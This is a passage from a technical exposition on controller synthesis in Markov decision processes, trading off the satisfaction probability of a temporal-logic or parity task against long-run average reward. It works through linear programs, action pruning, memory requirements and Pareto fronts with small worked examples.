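Chatterjee and Doyen treat the step from a single round to the whole run only briefly. A failure probability of 1/i does not by itself rule out infinitely many bad rounds, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. The limit inferior also depends on the running average in the middle of a round, and the bound covers only complete rounds. Longer payoff phases solve both problems. The agent can choose ℓᵢ large enough that round i falls short with probability at most 1/i² and that the unpredictable opening of the next round is almost always a negligible share of all steps so far. Since the sum of 1/i² is finite, with probability one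 only finitely many rounds fail.

In {w, c}, the payoff policy stays in w and returns from c, while the visiting policy goes to c. Starting in w, the agent needs one step to reach c, and i steps of the payoff policy are enough in round i. It returns to w and then stays i − 1 times, so the round has i + 1 steps and earns i − 1. The average after n complete rounds is

(0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) / (2 + 3 + … + (n + 1)) = (n − 1)/(n + 3),

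which is about 0.96 after 100 rounds and tends to 1, although the agent needs unbounded memory to count the rounds.

The lemma does not apply to a component whose smallest priority is odd. In the machine model, the best mean payoff over all three states is 20, but an agent can earn it only by waiting in repair, and every run that keeps returning there fails.

### Maximizing the probability of the joint event

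For a threshold ν, the algorithm keeps the accepting components whose best mean payoff is at least ν. These are the winning components, and Win is the set of all their states. The lemma justifies the earlier reduction of the joint event to reaching a winning component. All that remains is to maximize the probability q(x) of reaching Win from each state x, which takes another linear program:

minimize Σ q(x)

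subject to q(x) = 1 for x in Win, q(x) ≥ 0 for all x, and, for every other state x and action a,

q(x) ≥ Σ T(x, a)(y) · q(y), with the sum over y.

The last constraint requires each state's value to be at least the value of each of its actions. The minimization rules out values higher than the constraints require. For d, for example, the constraint is q(d) ≥ q(d), which every number satisfies, and the minimization sets q(d) to 0.

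With ν = 5, only {r} is winning, and the program gives q(r) = 1 and q(w) = q(c) = q(d) = 0. In s, "safe" is then worth 0 and "risky" is worth 0.9, so the agent takes "risky".

With ν = 1, both components are winning. "Safe" has value 1 and "risky" still has value 0.9, so the agent takes "safe" and follows the combined policy in {w, c}. At ν = 1.001, {w, c} would no longer be winning, and the agent would switch to "risky".

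Chatterjee and Doyen show that the entire computation takes polynomial time. With priorities up to d, the search for components has about d/2 rounds. Each round needs one split into maximal end components and at most n mean-payoff calculations, where n is the number of states. Linear programming does each calculation in polynomial time. Between rounds, the algorithm removes the winning components found so far and all states from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding them. No other end component contains such a state, so the removal loses no components and leaves less to search. The best earlier bound guaranteed only polynomial memory, which left open whether the running time had to be exponential.

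### Removing actions that lower the satisfaction probability

The lexicographic rule has no threshold, so every accepting component counts. Let p(x) be the highest satisfaction probability from state x, which equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting component. The program for q computes p if Win contains the states of all accepting components.

The agent then has to maximize its reward without giving up any of this probability. For every state x and action a,

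Σ T(x, a)(y) · p(y) ≤ p(x),

because the agent could take a and continue optimally from wherever it lands. If the two sides are equal, a preserves the satisfaction probability. The pruning step deletes every action for which the left side is smaller.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove for reachability and safety tasks that no optimal policy takes a deleted action. Their argument carries over to parity because the parity condition does not depend on how a run begins. If a deleted action lowers the satisfaction probability by δ and a policy takes it after a history that occurs with probability α, the policy's satisfaction probability is at most p(x₀) − αδ, where x₀ is the initial state. Later actions cannot make up for the loss. In the example model, p is 0 in d and 1 everywhere else. The left side for "risky" is 0.9, so the pruning step deletes it. An agent that took "risky" on one run in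 a hundred would lower its satisfaction probability by 0.01 · 0.1 = 0.001.

Taking one of the remaining actions once does not lower p, but the agent can still fail by repeating them. "Stay" leads from w to w, so it preserves p, but an agent that always stays never sees c again. In the machine model, p is 1 in all three states, so the pruning step deletes nothing. An agent that maximized its mean payoff among the remaining actions would wait in repair forever, earn 20 per step and fail with certainty.

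Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show that pruning is enough for safety tasks, such as never entering a bad state, because every policy that uses only the remaining actions is optimal. From a state where safety is not certain, every policy has some chance of reaching a bad state within a bounded number of steps. With probability one, a run therefore either fails or reaches a region where the remaining actions keep it safe for good. Pruning is not enough for reachability tasks, because an agent can use only the remaining actions and still postpone success indefinitely. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) makes the same distinction for ordered lists of objectives. In that setting, a deterministic memoryless strategy is optimal if and only if its choices are locally optimal and it meets a further condition for each reachability objective in the list.

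Randomization is one way to prevent endless postponement. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (2021) ranks safety first, an LTL task second and a quantitative return third. After pruning, its policies choose every remaining action with positive probability and can still come arbitrarily close to the best return. In the example model, an agent that chooses "go" with probability η each time it is in w satisfies the task with probability one and has a mean payoff of (1 − η)/(1 + η), or about 0.98 for η = 0.01. Randomizing this way works for Büchi conditions because extra visits to other states don't violate them. In the machine model, such an agent would return to repair infinitely often and fail the task.

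### Choosing where to settle

With a general parity condition, the agent must eventually commit to one accepting component. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* adds this commitment to the model as an extra action, called "settle" here. In a state x of an accepting component, "settle" leads to a final state with value g(x), the best mean payoff in the largest accepting component that contains x. The action represents staying in that component forever and following the combined policy from the lemma.

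The original construction covers only states from which the agent can satisfy the task with probability one. Extending it to the full lexicographic problem requires the pruning step and a value for failed runs. Let Z be the set of states with p(x) = 0. No action leads out of Z, and the task has already failed there, so the priorities no longer matter. Every maximal end component in Z therefore also gets a "settle" action, whose value is the best mean payoff in that component.

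An agent with the highest satisfaction probability can fail only by entering Z. If it failed with positive probability while p stayed above zero, it could do better by switching to an optimal policy at some point. The agent must therefore settle with probability one, either in an accepting component or in Z. To enforce this, we add a constant K to every reward so that all rewards are positive. This raises every mean payoff by K and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If a run that never settles counts as zero, it is now worth less than any run that settles. The last linear program is

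minimize Σ v(x)

subject to v(x) ≥ 0 for all x, v(x) ≥ g(x) wherever "settle" is available, and, for every state x and remaining action a,

v(x) ≥ Σ T(x, a)(y) · v(y), with the sum over y.

An optimal memoryless policy for this model settles with probability one, and v(x₀) − K is the lexicographic optimum of the average reward. The remaining actions keep the expected value of p constant from step to step, and p is 1 in every accepting component and 0 in Z. The agent therefore settles in an accepting component with probability exactly p(x₀), which is the required satisfaction probability.

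In the example model, K = 1 is enough. The component values are 2 for {w, c}, 11 for {r} and 1 for {d}. The pruning step has deleted "risky", so v(s) = v(w) = 2, and the best average reward is 2 − 1 = 1. If the model had no "safe" action, p(s) would be 0.9 and the pruning step would keep "risky". The program would then give v(s) = 0.9 · 11 + 0.1 · 1 = 10, which corresponds to an average reward of 10 − 1 = 9.

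To adapt the method to the conditional rule, we set the value of settling in Z to 0 and divide the result by p(x₀) before subtracting K. Without "safe", this gives 0.9 · 11/0.9 − 1 = 10, the average on successful runs. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues conjecture that their own reduction to an ordinary optimization problem works for any measurable second objective. They have proved this for safety tasks with mean payoff and for reachability tasks with the number of steps.

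### Passing through an accepting component

"Settle" is optional, so the agent can enter an accepting component and leave it again. An algorithm that plans only as far as the first accepting component can therefore miss the best policy. Suppose the machine starts in the slow mode. The component {slow} is accepting and worth 3, so such an algorithm would keep the machine there. Every reward for settling is already positive, so we can set K = 0, and the program for v then gives 8 in all three states. The best policy is to go through repair once, change to the fast mode and settle there. A single visit to repair does not affect the parity condition or the mean payoff.

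Leaving {w, c} can also have an uncertain outcome. Suppose state c in the example model had another action that led to r with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a new state e, which has label c and a loop with reward 0. The task succeeds in both r and e, so pruning keeps the action. Its value is 0.2 · 10 + 0.8 · 0 = 2, compared with 1 for settling in {w, c}, so the agent should take it. If the probability of reaching r were only 0.05, the value would be 0.5 and the agent should settle. If the action led to d instead of e, pruning would delete it however large the reward in r was.

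Voloshin and colleagues also plan a policy for each accepting maximal end component first and then a route to these components. Their route planner treats a component's long-run cost as a terminal cost that the agent incurs on arrival, so the agent stays in the first accepting component it enters. For simplicity, their main analysis ignores paths between accepting components, which they leave to an appendix. Ignoring these paths does not change the long-run cost if no path that preserves the satisfaction probability leads from one accepting component to another with a lower long-run cost.

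### Running time and the cost of the automaton

For both rules, the running time is polynomial in the size of the product MDP, including the number of digits in its probabilities and rewards. The lexicographic rule requires only the pruning test and one more linear program.

The number of states in the product is at most the number in the process times the number in the automaton. For many practical tasks, the automaton is small. An automaton for visiting each of k places infinitely often can check for the places in a fixed order, which takes k + 1 states. With ten places and a process of 1,000 states, the product has at most 11,000 states. In the worst case, however, a deterministic parity automaton has doubly exponential size, which makes the total running time doubly exponential too. The running time remains polynomial only in the size of the process. With a suitable limit-deterministic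 Büchi automaton, the search for accepting components needs only one round, for priority 0.

*Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* reports running times for QUASY, a tool that implements its method. In one series of tests, a controller grants a shared resource to one client at a time and receives a higher reward when fewer clients are waiting. From two clients to seven, the MDP grows from 13 states to 2,315 and the computation time from 0.50 to 34.28 seconds. Each additional client doubles the size of the specification, so even a polynomial algorithm slows down quickly as clients are added. With four clients, requiring the controller to grant every request within four steps lowers the best average reward from 2.520 to 2.366 and increases the size of the controller from 8 states to 125. Both tests use safety tasks, so they do not measure how long the search for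 accepting components takes.

The pruning test is sensitive to rounding errors because it checks whether two computed numbers are exactly equal. A rounding error can delete a harmless action or keep a harmful one. Allowing a small tolerance is unsafe because losses accumulate. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a dead end and otherwise returns to the same state, an agent that takes it a million times has about a 63% chance of reaching the dead end. Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids the problem but is slower.

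If p(x₀) = 1, the test needs no arithmetic. A graph algorithm finds all states with p(x) = 1 in time proportional to d · n^(3/2), where n is the size of the MDP, and the agent keeps exactly the actions that lead only to such states. The result depends on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

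## When does an optimal policy need infinite memory?

In {w, c}, the agent achieves the optimal mean payoff of 1 by staying in w for longer and longer periods, which requires unbounded memory. Finite-memory policies can get arbitrarily close to 1 but cannot reach it. In {r}, a memoryless policy is optimal.

### Three ways to keep returning to c

If the agent stays in w exactly k times before each trip to c, its mean payoff is k/(k + 2). This is 1/3 for k = 1, 0.9 for k = 18 and 0.99 for k = 198, and it is below 1 for every k.

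Alternatively, the agent can leave w with probability p each time it is there, which gives a mean payoff of (1 − p)/(1 + p). This is within 0.01 of the optimum when p is at most 1/199, or about 0.005. At p = 1/199, the agent stays an average of 198 times before each trip, the same number as in the deterministic policy with the same payoff.

Finally, the agent can stay n times in round n, which is one more stay per round than in the combined policy described earlier. Its average after N rounds is

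(N + 1)/(N + 5).

The running average rises while the agent stays in w and falls during each trip, so it is lowest at the end of a round. These lowest values tend to 1, so the mean payoff is exactly 1. Convergence is slow, and the end-of-round average reaches 0.99 only after 395 rounds, or 79,000 steps, whereas an agent with k = 198 averages 0.99 over its first cycle.

| Policy in w | Memory | Probability of GF c | Mean payoff | Steps between visits to c |
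|---|---|---|---|---|
| always stay | none | 0 | 1 | no visits |
| stay k times, then go | k + 1 modes | 1 | k/(k + 2) | k + 2 |
| go with probability p > 0 | none | 1 | (1 − p)/(1 + p) | 1 + 1/p on average |
| stay n times in round n | unbounded | 1 | 1 | n + 2 in round n |

As p approaches 0, the mean payoff of the randomized policy tends to 1 and its satisfaction probability remains 1. But at p = 0 the agent never leaves w, and the satisfaction probability drops to 0. There is no smallest positive p, so for every memoryless policy that satisfies the task, there is a better one. Under the lexicographic rule, an agent that starts with "safe" and has only finite memory can always improve its policy but never reach the optimum.

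### Why finite memory falls short

Suppose a deterministic policy has m memory modes. If the agent is in w twice with the same mode and has not visited c in between, it will repeat the same steps forever and never visit c again. To satisfy the task, it can therefore stay in w at most m − 1 times in a row, which limits its mean payoff to (m − 1)/(m + 1). A payoff of 0.99 requires 199 modes. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) uses the same argument for a very similar two-state loop. A player who never spends more than m consecutive positions in the rewarding state gets a payoff of at most m/(m + 1), although the value of the game is 1.

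Randomizing a finite-memory policy does not remove the limit. The states of the model and the modes of the memory form a finite Markov chain, and every run eventually settles in one of its recurrent sets. If that set does not include c, the run fails the task. If it does, the agent spends a fixed positive share f of its steps at c. Each visit takes two steps without reward, so the mean payoff is 1 − 2f, which is less than 1. The probability that a run from w satisfies GF c and has a mean payoff of 1 is therefore zero with finite memory, but one with unbounded memory.

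Limiting memory can change the agent's first decision. Under the joint-event rule with ν = 1, an agent with unbounded memory takes "safe" and succeeds with probability one. An agent with finite memory has no chance of success after "safe", so it should take "risky" and succeed with probability 0.9. If the designer lowers ν to 0.999, both agents take "safe", because 1,998 stays before each trip are enough.

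An optimal policy can need infinite memory even without a temporal-logic task. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with two states. Looping in the first state earns one unit of one kind of reward per step, looping in the second earns one unit of another kind, and moving between the states earns nothing. The agent must average at least 0.5 of each kind on the same run. It can do so with probability one by dividing its time equally between the states and moving less and less often, but any finite-memory policy succeeds with probability zero.

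If only the expected averages have to be 0.5, the agent can toss a coin once and then loop in one of the two states forever. It needs to remember only whether it has made the toss. The agent needs infinite memory when it must achieve both long-run results on a single run and loses some reward each time it moves between the states.

### At least ν or strictly more than ν

Suppose an agent must satisfy a parity condition and reach a mean-payoff threshold ν with probability one. Chatterjee and Doyen state that the agent may need infinite memory if the mean payoff must be at least ν, but that finite memory is always enough if it must be strictly greater than ν.

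To meet the strict requirement, the agent must reach an accepting component whose best mean payoff v\* is greater than ν. It can then give up part of the difference v\* − ν to visit the smallest priority at a steady rate. The non-strict requirement also allows v\* to equal ν. In that case, if the visits reduce reward, making them at any steady rate brings the average below ν, so the agent has to make them increasingly rare.

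A non-strict threshold ν therefore requires infinite memory only if ν equals the best mean payoff of some accepting component. A finite model has only finitely many such values, and not all of them require infinite memory. In the example model, ν = 1 requires it if the agent takes "safe", but ν = 10 requires no memory in {r}.

Finite memory is enough to reach v\* if and only if the linear program for the best mean payoff in a component has an optimal solution in which the actions with positive shares form an accepting end component. In {w, c}, the only optimal solution gives the whole share to "stay", and {w} is a rejecting component, so finite memory is not enough. If "go" earned 2 instead of 0, a trip to c and back would earn as much per step as staying in w, and the agent could alternate between the two states forever with a mean payoff of 1.

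A designer who chooses the threshold ν can avoid the critical values by setting it slightly lower. The lexicographic rule doesn't allow this because it requires the best average reward, which always puts the threshold at the critical value.

Subtracting ν from every reward changes the threshold from ν to zero. For ν = 1, "stay" then gives reward 0 and each trip to c lowers the total reward by 2. Dantam and Mayr describe a similar sequence, which they call pathological, with a reward of −1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and 0 at all other steps. Its mean payoff is 0 even though the total falls without limit. An energy condition requires the running sum plus a finite starting credit never to fall below zero, so it would exclude this sequence. For parity combined with an energy condition, Chatterjee and Doyen show that 2nW memory modes are enough, where n is the number of states and W is the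 largest absolute value of the integer rewards.

### How much memory a strict threshold takes

Gimbert, Oualhadj and Paul (2011), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for Markov Decision Processes with Parity and Positive-Average Conditions*, show that finite memory suffices for an optimal policy when the agent must satisfy a parity condition and have a positive average. Oualhadj (2012), in *Le problème de la valeur dans les jeux stochastiques*, finds that exponential memory is enough for this problem and that some models require it.

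In {w, c}, this growth appears when the threshold is very close to 1. Suppose the mean payoff must exceed 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. A deterministic policy that stays k times before every trip then needs k > 2ᵇ⁺¹ − 2. For b = 20, k must be at least 2,097,151, so the policy needs more than two million memory modes, although the threshold has only 20 binary digits.

Dantam and Mayr prove that randomization can replace all of this memory. In every finite MDP, some memoryless randomized policy is optimal for parity with a strictly positive mean payoff. For b = 20 in the example, leaving w with probability 2⁻²¹ is enough.

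Their proof uses a policy that takes every action of a component with positive probability. Let μ\* be an optimal solution of the linear program for an accepting component with v\* > ν. Let u(x, a) be the long-run shares of an agent that chooses uniformly at random among the component's actions, with W as before.

1. For a small δ > 0, set μ(x, a) = (1 − δ)μ\*(x, a) + δu(x, a). Because the balance equations are linear, this mixture also satisfies them.
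2. In each state x, choose action a with probability μ(x, a)/Σ μ(x, b), with the sum over the component's actions b in x. The long-run shares of the resulting policy are exactly μ.
3. Since every action of the component has positive probability, the agent visits every state in it infinitely often with probability one. The smallest recurring priority is therefore the smallest in the component, which is even.
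4. The mean payoff is at least v\* − 2δW, so it is greater than ν if δ < (v\* − ν)/(2W).

Dantam and Mayr take the mixture of shares from Brázdil and colleagues' proof for several long-run averages and add the observation about parity. Outside the accepting components, the agent follows a deterministic memoryless policy that maximizes its probability of reaching a suitable one.

In {w, c}, the uniformly random policy gives each of the three actions a share of 1/3. Mixing it with the optimal solution gives "stay" a share of 1 − 2δ/3, which is also the mean payoff. With δ = 0.015, the payoff is 0.99 and the probability of leaving w is 1/199. The general bound in step 4 guarantees only 0.97 here, so it can be quite loose.

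The construction also works for the lexicographic rule. The agent follows the lexicographic policy until it reaches the accepting component where it would settle, then switches to the randomized policy. For every ε > 0, this gives a memoryless policy on the product with the highest possible satisfaction probability and an average reward within ε of the optimum.

Deterministic memoryless policies are much weaker. In w, such a policy must either always stay and fail the task, or always go and earn nothing. Finding the best one is also harder. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* reports that this problem is NP-complete for mean payoff with parity, while computing the optimal value over all policies takes only polynomial time. Restricting the search to simpler policies can therefore make the computation harder, unless those policies can randomize.

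In practice, the saving in memory is smaller than it sounds. A 21-bit counter can track two million modes, and simulating an event of probability 2⁻²¹ takes up to 21 fair coin tosses. Infinite memory is not much of an obstacle either, because the combined policy needs only a counter to time its switches, and a 64-bit counter could count a billion steps per second for more than 500 years.

### Visits that become ever rarer

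A more serious objection is that an agent with an optimal policy visits c less and less often. If it stays n times in round n, it waits about 1,400 steps between visits after a million steps, and about 45,000 after a billion. An inspector who watches 100 consecutive steps, starting at a random moment around the millionth step, has about a 7% chance of seeing a visit to c. Around the billionth step, the chance is about 0.2%. The chance tends to zero for an inspection of any fixed length.

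Every other optimal policy in {w, c} must also let the average gap between visits grow without limit. If the agent never let more than B steps pass between visits, its mean payoff would be at most 1 − 2/B, which is below the optimal value of 1.

The lexicographic rule doesn't favour the policies with the shortest gaps either. An agent that stays 2 times, then 4, then 8 and so on also satisfies the task with probability one and has a mean payoff of 1. In its first million steps, it completes only 18 trips and loses about 40 units of reward to them, while the agent that stays n times in round n completes 1,411 trips and loses about 2,800 units. A designer choosing between them by measured reward would pick the agent with the longer gaps.

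The beginning of a run does not count, so for its first million steps an optimal agent could even behave exactly like one that never visits c.

The policy's long waits do not violate GF c, which sets no limit on the wait. If they are unacceptable, the designer has left something out of the formula. This omission usually does little harm when the task is the only objective, because a memoryless policy on the product can then achieve the highest satisfaction probability, and its expected gap between visits to the smallest priority is finite once it reaches an accepting component. Adding an average reward gives the agent a reason to delay, and unbounded memory lets it delay longer each time.

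### Accepting slightly less reward

The designer can ask for a near-optimal policy instead. With k = 198, the agent gives up 0.01 in average reward and visits c every 200 steps forever. A 100-step inspection then has a 50% chance of including a visit, no matter how long the agent has been running. Halving the loss to 0.005 doubles the gap between visits to 400 steps.

The randomized policy with p = 1/199 has the same average gap of 200 steps, but individual gaps vary. About 0.65% of its stays last at least 1,000 steps, and in an infinite run, stays of every length occur infinitely often with probability one. The deterministic policy needs 199 memory modes to rule out such long stays. Whether the extra memory is worthwhile depends on how much damage a single long wait does. An average may be enough for a routine measurement, but a battery that lasts 300 steps needs a fixed limit on the gap.

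In other models, the gaps can be much longer for the same loss of reward. Under the randomized policy from the proof, the expected gap between visits to a state x is at most 1/(δu(x)), where u(x) is the share of steps that a uniformly random agent spends in x. If x lies behind 20 consecutive two-way choices and every wrong choice sends the agent back to the start, u(x) is less than one millionth. Under a better policy, the agent would head straight for x at random moments and choose uniformly only among the actions it needs.

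With near-optimal policies, the designer has to decide how much reward to give up for a shorter wait, which is the kind of decision strict priority was supposed to avoid. This is easier than choosing the weight λ in a weighted sum because it doesn't affect the satisfaction probability. For some tasks, no finite-memory policy is even near-optimal. *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) gives an example in which one parity condition must hold on every run and another with probability one.

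### Limiting the gaps in the specification

Alternatively, the designer can write the limit into the task and require that c hold at least once in any B consecutive positions. In LTL, this is

G(c ∨ X c ∨ XX c ∨ … ∨ Xᴮ⁻¹ c),

where ∨ means "or" and Xᴮ⁻¹ stands for B − 1 copies of X. An automaton can check the formula by counting the steps since the last c, which takes B + 1 states including one for failure. The counter is now part of the product, so a deterministic memoryless policy on the product can be optimal. In {w, c}, it stays B − 2 times before each trip and has a mean payoff of (B − 2)/B, which is 0.9 for B = 20 and 0.99 for B = 200. This is a safety task, and a failure becomes visible after at most B steps.

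The limit can reduce the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0 if the agent doesn't fully control how long a trip takes. Suppose "go" failed one time in ten and left the agent in w without a reward. GF c would still have a satisfaction probability of 1 after "safe", because the agent could try again. But an endless run contains B failures in a row with probability one, whatever B is, so the stricter task would have a satisfaction probability of 0 after "safe". This is true even for B = 200, although the chance that 200 given attempts all fail is only 10⁻²⁰⁰.

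After "risky", the satisfaction probability would still be 0.9, because c always holds in r. An agent following the lexicographic rule would now switch from "safe" to "risky", accepting a one-in-ten chance of ending up in d to avoid a delay that would almost certainly not occur within any machine's lifetime. Requiring a long-run share of visits to c, such as one step in 200, would allow occasional delays and keep "safe" acceptable, but it would not limit the length of any single gap.

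## How is satisfaction probability traded against average reward?

Strict priority for the task leaves the agent in s only one acceptable action, however much reward it costs. If the designer requires only a satisfaction probability of at least θ, the agent can also choose between "safe" and "risky" at random. Suppose it takes "risky" with probability q, and after "safe" it visits c more and more rarely. Then

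P = 1 − 0.1q and G = (1 − q) · 1 + q · 9 = 1 + 8q.

Eliminating q gives

G = 1 + 80(1 − P), for P from 0.9 to 1.

These pairs form the Pareto front, where the agent can't raise one value without lowering the other. No policy lies above the front, because every policy in the model mixes four extreme cases: (P, G) = (0.9, 9) for "risky", (1, 1) for the best loop through c, (1, 0) for always going to c, and (0, 1) for staying in w forever.

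| Required probability θ | Probability of "risky" | Best average reward | Best reward of a deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each additional hundredth of satisfaction probability costs 0.8 in average reward.

### One linear program for the whole problem

In larger models, a linear program finds the best mixture. Křetínský (2021), in *LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis*, formulates it on the product MDP with three groups of variables:

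- N(x, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state x before it settles in an end component;
- z(x), the probability that the agent settles while it is in x;
- μ(x, a), the long-run share of steps in which the agent takes a in x, now averaged over all runs.

The program is

maximize Σ μ(x, a) · rew(x, a)

subject to all variables being at least 0 and to five conditions:

1. Flow before settling. For every state y, with 1(y = x₀) equal to 1 in the initial state and 0 elsewhere,
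   1(y = x₀) + Σ N(x, a) · T(x, a)(y) = Σₐ N(y, a) + z(y).
2. The agent settles with probability one: Σ z(x) = 1, with the sum over all states in maximal end components.
3. For every maximal end component C, the sum of z(x) over C equals the sum of μ(x, a) over C.
4. Flow after settling. For every state y,
   Σₐ μ(y, a) = Σ μ(x, a) · T(x, a)(y).
5. The sum of μ(x, a) over all accepting components is at least θ.

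The first condition equates the expected number of arrivals in y with the expected number of departures, where settling counts as a departure. The third condition holds because a run that settles in C spends all its later steps there. If the agent settles in C with probability 0.3, the states of C account for 0.3 of all steps in the long run, averaged over runs. For the same reason, the fifth condition can express a probability of success as a share of time.

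For θ = 0.95, an optimal solution in the example model has N(s, safe) = N(s, risky) = 0.5. The settling probabilities are 0.5 in w, 0.45 in r and 0.05 in d, and the shares of "stay" and the two loops equal these probabilities. The settling probabilities in the accepting components total 0.95, the minimum that the fifth condition requires, and the average reward is 0.5 · 1 + 0.45 · 10 + 0.05 · 0 = 5.

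Křetínský assumes a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, so a maximal end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. With a general parity condition, an accepting component can lie inside a rejecting one, as {fast} does in the machine model. In that case, we can give each accepting component its own copy of z and μ. Settling in {fast} counts as success and earns 8, while waiting in repair counts as failure and earns 20. If the machine must succeed with probability at least θ, the best average reward is 8θ + 20(1 − θ) = 20 − 12θ, which falls from 20 at θ = 0 to 8 at θ = 1.

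If θ and the average reward are the only concerns, the agent can also compute the best average reward in each component, then decide which component to settle in. Křetínský argues for a single program because fixing the behaviour in each component separately would be too inflexible once further requirements connect the components.

### From the numbers to a policy

To turn a solution into a policy, the agent needs one bit of memory that records whether it has settled. Before that, in state x, it settles with probability

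z(x) / (z(x) + Σ N(x, b)), with the sum over the actions b in x,

and otherwise takes each action a with a probability proportional to N(x, a). Once it has settled in a component C, it tries to reproduce the shares μ(x, a), divided by their total over C.

In {w, c}, the solution for θ = 0.95 gives the whole share to "stay". As before, an agent with finite memory that satisfies the task can therefore only approach the optimum. In a nearly identical example, Křetínský gives the agent unbounded memory and lets it leave with probability 1/n at step n. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, the agent leaves infinitely often with probability one, but it leaves only about 14 times in the first million steps.

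Křetínský proves that every policy meeting the requirements yields a solution of the program, and that every solution yields a policy, possibly with unbounded memory. With a small loss of reward, the settled agent can again use a memoryless randomized policy. For example, if it leaves w with probability 1/199, it achieves P = 0.95 and G = 0.5 · 0.99 + 0.5 · 9 = 4.995. A finite-memory policy can reach only the end point (0.9, 9) on the example model's front, because every other point gives some weight to the loop through c.

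### The shape of the front

As θ grows, the optimal value of the program falls along straight segments that become steeper, because the agent first makes the changes that lose the least average reward per unit of satisfaction probability gained. In the earlier variant where an agent at r can abandon the checkpoint and earn 20 per step from then on, abandoning it on every run gives P = 0 and G = 0.9 · 20 = 18. The front runs from (0, 18) to (0.9, 9) and on to (1, 1). Raising the satisfaction probability by 0.01 lowers average reward by 0.1 on the first segment and by 0.8 on the second.

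Maximizing the weighted sum G + λP yields only the corners of such a front. The solution is (P, G) = (0, 18) for λ below 10, (0.9, 9) for λ between 10 and 80, and (1, 1) for λ above 80. At λ = 80 all points on the second segment tie, so tuning λ can't single out a satisfaction probability of 0.95. A designer who wants that probability can set θ = 0.95 in the program instead.

Weighted sums are still useful for drawing the front. The designer first computes the front's two end points and chooses λ so that both have the same weighted sum. If some policy has a higher weighted sum, it gives a new corner, and the designer repeats the step between that corner and each of the two points. If not, the straight line between the two points is part of the front. Finding a front with k corners requires solving about 2k linear programs.

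The number of corners can be very large, so some algorithms compute only an approximate front. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows how to do this for the probabilities of several LTL properties in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) does the same for several average rewards, in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The time grows exponentially with the number of objectives, but this matters little here because there are only two. The satisfaction probability can serve as one of the average rewards if the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in an accepting component after it has settled there.

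Under the joint-event rule, the front is instead a staircase. The probability drops from 1 to 0.9 when ν exceeds 1 and to 0 when ν exceeds 10, and randomization adds no points between the steps. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* proves a similar result for several average rewards that must all reach their thresholds on the same run. That front has only finitely many probabilities, because each is the highest probability of reaching one of finitely many collections of end components.

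### Is a coin toss an acceptable way to meet a threshold?

At θ = 0.95, half of the runs carry no risk after the coin toss and the other half carry a risk of 10%, twice the 5% the designer allowed. In a fleet of 1,000 machines, about 500 would earn 1 per step, 450 would earn 10 and 50 would end up in d, so the fleet as a whole keeps to the limit. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, mention surveillance drones as a case where efficiency may justify losing some of the machines. But someone who owns a single machine gets no benefit from the 500 safe ones if the coin selects "risky".

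Part of this complaint applies to any probability threshold. By Lévy's zero–one law, the chance of success given the history so far tends to 1 on almost every successful run and to 0 on almost every failed one, so no policy can keep it at 0.95 forever. A threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore a statement about many possible runs, even if the agent's policy is deterministic.

A deterministic policy can also base its choice on chance events in the environment, which has the same effect as flipping a coin. Suppose the agent passes a traffic light on the way to s, and the light is red or green with equal probability. If the agent takes "safe" after red and "risky" after green, it achieves P = 0.95 and G = 5, and half of its runs face the same 10% risk. A designer who objects to that risk has to forbid "risky" itself.

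In the original model, nothing random happens before the agent reaches s, so a deterministic policy cannot use memory in place of the coin flip. If θ rises from 0.9 to 0.9001, the best average reward drops from 9 to 1 for deterministic policies, but only to 8.992 for randomized ones. A designer who requires a deterministic policy is better off inspecting the available policies before choosing θ, because a tiny increase in θ can eliminate most of the reward.

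Deterministic policies are also harder to compute, as the NP-completeness result for mean payoff with parity suggests. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021) uses an integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and can represent yes-or-no decisions about actions. No known algorithm solves all such programs in polynomial time. The method searches for deterministic finite-memory policies whose runs all end in the same recurrent set of states. In the example model, this excludes "risky", which can lead to either r or d. The method would therefore have to choose "safe" even for θ = 0.9, where the deterministic policy that takes "risky" meets the requirement and earns 9.

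### Switching when a task is finished

Xuan and Wang study the trade-off between two tasks instead of between a task and an average reward. Both tasks must be in co-safe LTL, the fragment in which every run that satisfies a formula has a finite beginning that guarantees success. For example, "visit A and later B" is co-safe, but GF c is not.

Their agent maximizes the probability of a task φ while completing a task ψ with probability at least τ. Until it completes one of the two, it follows a policy that may randomize. After completing φ, it maximizes the probability of ψ, and after completing ψ, it maximizes the probability of φ. Xuan and Wang prove that for every policy, some policy of this kind is at least as good on both tasks. Their proof has two parts:

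1. Once φ is complete, nothing the agent does can undo it, so concentrating on ψ costs nothing. The same is true with the tasks exchanged.
2. Before the first completion, a memoryless policy on the product with both automata can match the expected number of times that any other policy takes each action in each state. If that policy could wander forever without completing either task, they first replace the wandering with an attempt to complete one.

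A linear program over these expected numbers, which play the role of N above, then finds the best policy.

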